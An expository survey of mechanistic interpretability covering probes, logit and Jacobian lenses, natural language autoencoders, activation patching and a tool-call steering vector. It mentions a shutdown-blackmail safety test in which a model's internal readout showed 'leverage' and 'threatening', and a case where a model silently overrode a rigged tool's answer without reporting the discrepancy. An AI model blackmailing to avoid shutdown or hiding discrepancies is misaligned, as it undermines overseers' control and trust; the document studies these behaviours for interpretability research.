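# Mechanistic Interpretability of How Neural Networks Turn Representations into Actions

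## Representations, actions and what would make the link between them sound

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output, based on the numbers inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody writes the resulting computation by hand or knows in advance what it will be. Much research in the field concerns what a network represents, meaning whether its internal numbers carry information about things like the language of a sentence or the position of a chess piece. Other research concerns how the network turns what it represents into an action, such as a word, a tool call, a move in a game or a motor command. These are separate questions because a network can represent a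 fact and still not use it when it acts.

### From input to action

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative values to zero), and passes on a new list. An activation is the list that a layer produces for a particular input. A neuron is a unit of a layer that produces one number in that list.

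Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list of numbers, or vector, for each token's position. Attention components move information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up information from an earlier noun. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of component add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

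r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. This makes it easy for an experimenter to remove or swap one component's contribution and then run the rest of the network.

The network multiplies the last vector by one more table of weights to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Software then picks either the token with the highest score or a random one, weighted by the probabilities.

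The effect of the output depends on that surrounding software. In a chatbot, the program prints the token, appends it to the input and runs the network again, so a reply is hundreds of small actions. A tool-using agent runs the same loop until the tokens spell out a command in an agreed format. Another program then executes the command, which might delete a file or make a payment. A game-playing network typically scores legal moves instead of words, and the program plays the highest-scoring one or feeds the scores into a search over future positions. Some robot models produce tokens that a decoder converts into movement, while others output quantities directly, such as a torque for each joint, many times a second.

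Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding the computation behind a behaviour work on a single generated token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to isolate. An agent's decision to delete a file, for example, is usually spread over many tokens.

### The network as two functions

It helps to write the network as one function applied to the result of another:

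action = g(h(x))

Here x is the input, h is the part of the network that builds the representation, and g is the mapping from representation to action. The researcher chooses where h stops and g starts. g includes most of the network's computation if the split is at an early layer, and almost none if it is just before the logits. In a transformer, h(x) must include the activations at every position, because attention in later layers uses them.

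Take an e-mail assistant with two possible actions: send a message now, or ask the user first. Suppose its activation has only two numbers, a for how urgent the message is and b for how doubtful the recipient's address looks, and suppose that g is this:

logit(send) = a − b

logit(ask) = b

For a message with a = 3 and b = 1, the logits are 2 for sending and 1 for asking first. The assistant sends the message, and softmax gives sending a probability of about 0.73. If b rises to 2 and a stays the same, the logits become 1 and 2, the assistant asks first, and the probability of sending drops to about 0.27. The assistant switches actions at a = 2b, which for this message is b = 1.5.

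Lowering a from 3 to 1 in the original message would also have flipped the action, with logits of 0 and 1. So an observer who sees only that the assistant stopped to ask cannot tell whether urgency fell or doubt rose. Now suppose the activation has a third number, c, which records the hour of the day and appears in neither formula. Anyone who inspects the activation can read the hour exactly, but changing c will not change the action. This is obvious from the formulas in a toy, but nobody has the formulas for a real network, and much of the field's difficulty lies in telling numbers like b, which affect the action, from numbers like c, which don't.

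### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Real activations have thousands of numbers and no labels. Researchers try to label units called features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts and causally affects the presence or expression of a concept. In practice the structure is usually a direction, meaning a fixed vector. To measure the strength of the feature, researchers multiply the activation by the vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. Adding more of the vector to the activation should change the model's behaviour accordingly. In the e-mail example, doubt about the address is the direction (0, 1). The idea that concepts generally correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also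 warn that a model may represent refusal in other ways even if researchers have found one direction that makes it refuse requests.

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, but neurons long seemed unsuitable because some respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Responding to unrelated inputs is weaker evidence of two meanings than it seems, because the neuron may have the same effect on later computation in both cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that plays a part in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes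 the token "John". When they judged neurons by output, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it as a layer of dimension n linearly representing many more than n features, and says work on small artificial networks has shown that it occurs in at least some situations. For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions along directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −½, an error that disappears if the next step sets negative values to zero. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads only ½. The arrangement therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together. Neurons can also be polysemantic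 without superposition, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If two features are at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though there are only as many features as dimensions.

The belief that networks store features in superposition, mixed together across shared neurons, shaped the field's tools. To separate the features before studying them, researchers train a second model. This is either a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation as a few active features from a very large set, or a transcoder, which does something similar for the computation of a whole layer. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the premise was mostly wrong. He had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a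 car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now holds that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out. He treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate "poles". By his preliminary estimate, about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing.

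Experiments on other models support part of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons almost fully accounted for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs, which made neurons as compact a unit of description as sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. It still describes some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

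The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) then tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number it must keep rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Neurons now look like a far better unit of description than most researchers thought in 2023, but a list of 286,000 neurons, each with a clear function, still does not explain why a model produced one word rather than another.

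### What "mechanistic" means

People studied the insides of neural networks long before the field was called "mechanistic interpretability". Barez and colleagues trace the interest back to the 1980s and earlier, including Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks spread concepts over many units. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term, and it first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and which were then drawing increasing scepticism. After some of the group moved to the AI company Anthropic, they compared their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code, and the comparison has remained in use.

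The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of it. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it finds causal mechanisms that link input to output through intermediate representations. In the broad technical sense, any inspection of a model's internals counts. The other two uses are cultural. One covers any work from the community that grew up around Olah's programme and AI safety, and the other covers all AI interpretability research. A paper can therefore be called mechanistic without reporting a causal finding. The narrow technical sense is the one that matters for claims about g, because even a detailed description of h(x) does not show whether the action depends on it.

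### Three questions about soundness

A mapping is normatively sound if it meets a stated standard for how the network should act and which considerations should influence its actions. Suppose a hospital uses a network to screen applications for nursing posts. The hospital's written rule is to invite everyone who has a valid nursing licence and at least two years of ward experience, and to reject everyone else.

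- **Does the action meet the specification?** The hospital can compare the network's decisions with the applicants' records. Only the input and the final action matter, and a network that rejects a licensed nurse with three years on a ward has failed.
- **Do the right considerations drive the action?** Suppose that all the qualified applicants this year, and none of the others, trained at the same three colleges. A network that goes by the name of the college gets every decision right, on a basis that the hospital would never accept. The reverse can happen too, when a network relies on licence and experience alone but miscounts the months. This is a question about g and what it responds to, although philosophers disagree about what acting for the right reasons requires.
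- **Is the standard itself right?** The two-year rule might shut out capable nurses who trained late or took time off to raise children. A network could apply the rule without error, and on the basis of licence and experience alone, while the rule remained unfair. The thing to judge here is the rule, not the network.

### What each kind of evidence could support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence about networks using a three-step hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a layer's activations correlate with refusals, a researcher can predict refusal from that layer, but the correlation does not show that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations makes refusals more or less frequent, then intervening there affects refusal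 under the conditions of the test, but this does not establish that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as the claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with. Even if that claim is true, it cannot be extended to other prompts without a further model of how the network works. Joshi and colleagues criticise researchers for often describing evidence from one step as if it supported a claim at a higher step.

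The kinds of evidence about actions differ in the same way, and the following is roughly the most that each could establish.

| Kind of evidence | Strongest claim it could support |
|---|---|
| Reading representations | Information about some property is present in the activations before the network acts. |
| Intervening on representations | Changing a particular pattern changes the action, under the tested conditions. |
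| Tracing circuits | Certain components and connections carry most of a behaviour on the prompts examined. |
| Reverse-engineering small agents | A known algorithm describes most of how one small network chooses its actions. |
| Mathematical results | Under stated assumptions, a given kind of evidence can or cannot single out one mechanism. |
| Tests with known answers | A method recovers the true mechanism at a certain rate in networks where researchers know it. |
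| Experiments on morally weighty decisions | Certain considerations, and not others, move the network's choice in the scenarios presented. |
| Investigations of real incidents | A particular internal pattern contributed to a harmful action that actually took place. |

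## Reading what a network represents before it acts

The mapping g can use only the information in the activations h(x). The least invasive way to study g is therefore to record those activations just before the network acts and work out what information they hold. The tools for this range from a small classifier that detects one property to a second language model that describes the activations in prose.

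### Linear probes

A probe is a classifier that takes a network's activation as input and predicts some property of the situation. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an e-mail assistant represents that a recipient's address looks doubtful. She runs the assistant on a few thousand labelled e-mails and saves the activation at one layer and position for each. The assistant's own weights stay as they are. A linear probe then computes

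p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w · h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the sum, over all the examples, of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a doubtful address and 0 for any other. If the probe is then accurate on e-mails it did not train on, the activations carry information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio popularised the method in 2016 by training a separate linear probe at every layer of an image classifier.

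High accuracy can come from the probe's own learning rather than from the network. With d numbers in each activation, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 examples, unless their activations are arranged in a special way, such as three lying on one line. Testing on new examples catches a probe that has only memorised its training examples, but it can miss one that has memorised which words go with which label, because the same words appear in the training and test data.

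John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that labels parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. A network has no reason to represent such an assignment, and a probe can do well on it only by memorising. They defined

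selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes and probes with an extra hidden layer predicted the real labels about equally well, but the hidden-layer probes predicted the random labels much better, which made their success on the real task less informative. Comparing the two kinds of labels also affected conclusions about the network. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate on the real labels than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective, meaning the gap between their accuracy on real and random labels was larger.

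Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses the property. Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so information from the input tends to stay there until a later component cancels it, whether or not any component uses it. A probe may also detect a property only because it correlates with something else the network uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on tasks in which a linguistic property, such as tense, did not affect the right answer, and probes still recovered the property. The same year, in *Amnesic Probing*, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's activations and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing it harmed the model's word predictions.

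### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A probe detects only the property that someone trained it to detect. A lens produces a ranked list of words from the network's own vocabulary, so it can turn up something that nobody thought to look for. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. A language model normally applies its table of output weights, W_U, only to the last vector in the residual stream. The logit lens applies it to a vector h from an earlier layer:

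logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the network as at the end. The assumption holds fairly well in late layers and badly in early ones. The tuned lens, a 2023 refinement, trains a linear map at each layer to reproduce the model's final output. A map trained in this way will exploit anything that correlates with the answer, however, and on problems with an unspoken middle step it tends to jump ahead to the answer.

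That last observation comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who built a lens at Anthropic out of causes and effects instead. Their starting point is the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. For the e-mail assistant, whose activation held urgency (a), doubt (b) and the hour (c), it looks like this:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
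| logit(send) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| logit(ask) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each entry is how much its row's score rises when its column's number rises by one. The hour's column is all zeros, so a reading based on this table would omit the hour, but a probe would still detect it.

In a real network the rates differ from one context to the next. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average them. At layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

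where t is the position of the activation and t′ is any position from t onwards. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The rates come from backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to trace how an output depends on earlier numbers. The result is one square table per layer, and the reading is

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

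The top words on the list are those the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across contexts in general. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the method would be the same as the logit lens. The method also gives each token its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of J-lens vectors could produce any activation. The "J-space" contains only the activations built by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise. They became meaningful a little over a third of the way through, and in the last few layers they turned into predictions of the next token.

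### Report, control and reasoning

Global workspace theory in neuroscience holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that many brain processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether the J-space has a similar function in a language model, and took no position on whether the model has experiences. Most of their tests combine reading with an intervention, because reading alone could not have shown whether the J-space has this function.

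In a test of the model's reports, researchers asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens readout, and the model then said "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "Rugby". They then built a direction for each concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

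Most tests of whether the model could control its representations involved only reading them. When the model copied a sentence about a painting after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" appeared in the readout partway through the word "crookedly". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction.

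To test reasoning, researchers used prompts that leave a middle step unstated, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the middle step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is strong evidence that some words in a readout stand for steps the model uses.

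Another experiment limits that conclusion by showing that a word can be about equally readable in several tasks but affect the model's actions in only some of them. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whether the task was to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks. For example, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence in the middle.

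When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, which requires some record of the number of characters. Yet numbers appeared in the readout only when a question required the count. An empty readout is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

### What a list of words leaves out

Outside reviewers mostly accepted that the lens finds something real. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he considered a simpler explanation for the swaps, that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, so changing the country also changes the capital directly. He thought this unlikely because, in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate step worked much better than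 swapping the answer. He still expects the lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, doubted that the J-space holds 25 separate ideas, as a count of active vectors suggests (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Further experiments supported their doubt. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 animals appeared within the first few items, including ones the model had not yet read. A word in the readout can therefore reflect a vague theme rather than a thought about that particular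 thing.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study AI consciousness, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but are not convinced that these form one unified system. Part of the evidence for unity is that J-space directions have unusually many connections. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to them as to ordinary patterns. But the method picks out directions by their influence on output, so it would tend to find influential ones even if each affected output by a different route. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues also object to using tokens as units, because "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" can each have a vector, while a concept with no single-token name has none.

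The list format also makes actions hard to explain. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. In one of their safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an e-mail assistant and discovered that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, its readout included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 ordinary runs. The list does not show whether these words reflected an option the model was considering, its recognition of a trap, or just the kind of story it was reading ("fake" and "fictional" also appeared).

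The post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Too little data is probably not the reason. The first attempt used only 30 text sequences, but a second with 150 gave essentially the same result, and Nanda found that ten short prompts were enough on larger models. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have a comparable workspace.

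Two refinements deal with noise in the averaging. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes the backward pass that computes the rates, so that fewer errors build up before it reaches the early layers. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey combined this change with a new form of averaging to make the J++ lens. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. They also filter out spurious words. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. It still uses a single linear map per layer and outputs single tokens, so Butlin and colleagues' complaint about vocabulary also applies to it.

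### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Natural language autoencoders give up the simplicity of a lens in return for full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, without seeing the activation, and tries to produce the original list of numbers. If z is the description, the error is the squared distance

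‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been trained on middle-layer activations in that position. The researchers therefore first have another model summarise snippets of text, then train both copies to convert between those summaries and the activations at the end of each snippet. Next, they train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, giving its descriptions a higher reward the smaller the reconstructor's error, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to match the original activation. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from where it started.

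The result is scored by the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the average error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. The first stage reaches about 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6–0.8. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

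The descriptions do contain false statements, though, and the rate of those about the input text stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were correct more often than those that appeared once. The reward partly explains these errors, because an invented detail on the right subject can help the reconstructor get close to the right numbers. Deleting a false but related claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false and unrelated one.

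These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the input with the input itself, but there is nothing similar to compare with a claim about what the model is computing. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, does not classify even implausible descriptions as false. If the text is a baking recipe, a description that mentions dogs is probably wrong about the computation, but nobody can rule it out from the text alone.

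Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as leads. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool that was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that, and a separate method that traces influence between features supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to mislead.

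Researchers can also get a model to describe an activation in words without training anything. They write a prompt with a placeholder, insert the activation there and let the model complete the text. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as a list of names, each followed by a short description, with the placeholder as the last name. If the inserted activation comes from a sentence about Paris, the model may continue with a description of a city in France. This is still a way of reading, because the original run is unaffected. But the prompt's wording affects the output, and the model can add facts it knows about Paris that were not in the activation.

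### When a readable pattern counts as a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding set out a standard for such claims in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). On her account, a pattern of activation represents a property only if it meets three conditions:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
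- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can be wrong about the property, and the network then behaves as if the error were true.

The third condition, that a representation can be mistaken, separates representing from merely indicating. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot be mistaken about it. Harding proposes testing for information with a probe. For the other two conditions, she proposes interventions, either removing the information to see whether performance suffers, or changing the pattern to indicate something false and checking that the behaviour changes to match.

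By this standard, "Spanish" in Sonnet 4.5 met the information condition in all four tasks because it was readable in each. It met the use condition only when the model had to name the language or reason from it. After the swap, the model misrepresented a Spanish passage as French.

Reading a network's representations can at most suggest that it misrepresents something. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the first Russian word. The model seems to have held a false belief about the user and acted on it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found faulty training data that would explain this. Without such supporting evidence, a mismatch between a reading and the facts could equally be an error in the probe or the verbalizer.

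Reading by itself can therefore establish only Harding's information condition. Suppose a probe on the hospital's screening network recovers both an applicant's ward experience and the name of her college from the activations just before the network selects her for an interview. Both facts were available to the mapping, but the probe doesn't show which one got her the interview.

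## Changing a representation and measuring the change in action

A researcher can test whether the ward experience or the college got the applicant her interview by changing the network's representation of one of them. The researcher leaves the application form as it is, overwrites the activations that carry the college's name, and runs the remaining layers. If the network now rejects the applicant, g was using the college on that application. Such experiments are interventions, the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy.

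### Patching, ablation, steering and direct logit attribution

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The experimenter picks two inputs, x and x′, that lead to different actions. She records the activation at some layer and position for x, then runs the network on x′ and makes the replacement

h(x′) ← h(x)

at that layer and position only. The rest of the network runs on the mixture. The e-mail assistant, with logit(send) = a − b and logit(ask) = b, sends a message with a = 3 and b = 1. Copying in b = 2 from a second message, also with a = 3, makes it ask first. If L is some measure of the output, such as one action's logit, the effect of a patch is

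share recovered = (L after patching − L(x′)) / (L(x) − L(x′))

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it closed the whole gap between the two runs. When the experimenter also has a hypothesis about what the copied pattern stands for, the patch is an interchange intervention.

Ablation removes something. The experimenter sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs, or removes only the part of the activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

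h ← h − (v · h) v

Setting b to 0 in the second message gives logits of 3 and 0, and the assistant sends it.

Steering adds a chosen vector, with a strength α that the experimenter sets:

h ← h + αv

Direct logit attribution leaves the network alone. Because the residual stream is a running total, anyone can split a logit into one term per component. If c is what a component added, u is the row of output weights for the action, and s is the number by which the model's rescaling step divides the vector on that run, then

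direct contribution = (u · c) / s

In the first e-mail, urgency adds 3 to the logit for sending and doubt subtracts 1, for a total of 2. The method counts only what a component adds directly to the output, so it misses a component that works by changing what later components do.

Researchers describe the results of all this with the words "sufficient" and "necessary", which have a slightly different meaning for each method.

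| Method | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | An activation from a run with the action produces the action in a run without it. | An activation from a run without the action stops it in a run with it. |
| Ablation | The action survives when the experimenter removes everything else. | The action disappears when the experimenter removes the component. |
| Steering | Adding the vector produces the action. | Subtracting the vector stops it. |
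| Direct logit attribution | Cannot show this, because nothing changes. | Cannot show this either. |

"Sufficient" and "necessary" have weaker meanings here than in ordinary speech. A "sufficient" activation still relies on the rest of the network to produce the action, and a "necessary" one may be dispensable on untested prompts.

### A vector for calling tools

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, applied these methods to a model's decision to call a tool or reply directly. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B, an open language model, run without a chain of thought. Its first token is a special marker if it is going to call a tool and ordinary text otherwise, so the decision can be measured from that one token.

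Almost any part of an agent's long prompt might influence that token, so the researchers changed just one word. Each prompt contained instructions, a description of a tool for writing files, a template for tool calls, and a programming task. The model called the tool when the request began with "write", "save" or a similar verb, and answered in text when it began with "discuss" or "explore". The researchers kept 500 pairs that showed this contrast, using 300 for analysis and holding out 200 for testing. Because they selected pairs this way, the tool-call rates before any intervention are exactly 100% and 0%.

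They then patched activations from "write" prompts into "discuss" prompts, one layer and position at a time. The patch worked at the verb in early layers and, in later layers, at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its response. At layer 24 of 36, replacing the activation at that one position produced a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt.

Patching a whole activation moves thousands of numbers at once. To find a simpler description, the researchers took the difference between the two activations in each of the 300 pairs and averaged:

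μ = average of [h(write prompt) − h(discuss prompt)]

Adding μ to the held-out "discuss" prompts raised the marker's average logit from 25.11 to 32.50, and every prompt now led to a tool call. Subtracting μ from the "write" prompts lowered the logit from 32.28 to 24.80, and no prompt did. The original gap was 32.28 − 25.11 = 7.17, so

sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / 7.17 ≈ 1.03

necessity = (32.28 − 24.80) / 7.17 ≈ 1.04

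Scores just above 1 mean that the vector slightly overshot. The switch in the top token is a stronger result than the logits. The logits would not be enough by themselves, because softmax depends only on the differences between them, so raising them all equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The vector also worked on tasks that were not used to find it. The researchers kept its direction, rescaled its length for each new task, and tested it on prompts for searching the web, querying a database and sending e-mail. It switched the decision both ways on all 100 pairs for each tool, while a random vector of the same length switched none.

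The intervention worked less well in long agent runs. The researchers took simulated customer-service conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools, and intervened at the next decision. Subtracting the original vector suppressed 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors changed 1.5% and 0.0% of these decisions, respectively. The vector therefore still has an effect in a realistic setting, but "necessary" no longer describes it well, since the model still made nearly two thirds of its calls after the subtraction. Adding the vector was not always sufficient either. It raised the marker's logit by 19.42 on average, far more than in the coding prompts, but 30% of the replies still began with text.

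Gong and colleagues repeated the study on six more models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, fitting a new vector for each. Sufficiency ranged from 0.81 to 1.03 and necessity from 0.61 to 1.04. The results varied much more in the long runs. Subtracting the vector suppressed 97.0% of calls in Qwen3-14B, while adding the vector induced calls on only 7.5% of turns in Qwen3.5-4B.

Random vectors sometimes affected calls too. In a separate test on coding prompts, a random vector at layer 24 induced calls on 18.7% of the "discuss" prompts, but on no more than 0.3% at the neighbouring layers. Another test used requests with no command in them, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the fitted vector at one and a half times its length stopped every call, while a random vector stopped 16.2%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the fitted vector also stopped every call, but the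 random one stopped 73.8%. Most of the effect in that model could therefore come from disturbing the activation in any direction.

### The default behind the vector

Gong and colleagues' results suggest that the model calls the tool by default and that a verb like "discuss" suppresses the call, rather than "write" triggering it through μ. With a neutral verb such as "consider" or "handle", the model's average probability of calling the tool was 0.85, against 0.004 with a verb like "discuss". The prompt's format template set this default. Without the template, the probability was close to zero for both kinds of request. With the template alone, and no tool description or instructions, it was above 0.99 for both. Including the tool description made the probability depend on what the user had asked for.

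To find how "discuss" affects this default, the researchers used transcoders to split the layers just before layer 24 into features. Verbs like "discuss" activated features whose output opposed μ, while "write" mostly left the default in place. Switching off five of these suppressing features, out of about 655,000 in total, raised the rate of tool calls on "discuss" prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. Adding μ therefore works largely by undoing a suppression. The five features account for only part of that suppression, and the researchers have not worked out how the wording of the request triggers it.

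This affects what we can infer from the vector about soundness. Adding μ removes a signal that the tool is not needed, without giving the agent a reason to use it. There is some evidence that the ordinary decision depends on more than the verb. "Review" led to calls on 4% of prompts when the tool wrote files and on 100% when it submitted reviews, which is roughly consistent with a sensible standard. But "write" still led to calls on 34% of prompts when the only tool was for submitting reviews, and the study did not assess whether the agent chose the right tool, gave valid arguments or completed the task.

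Results from the same model show why direct logit attribution should be paired with an intervention. One head in layer 25, among the several that work in parallel in each attention component, made almost the same direct contribution to the marker's logit on both kinds of prompt, a difference of 0.06. But patching its output into "discuss" prompts raised the call rate from 3.6% to 40.4%. A head in layer 33 differed by 7.91 in its direct contribution, but patching it raised the rate only to 8.5%. The layer 25 head affects the action through later layers, so ranking heads by direct contribution would have put it near the bottom.

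### Steering robots

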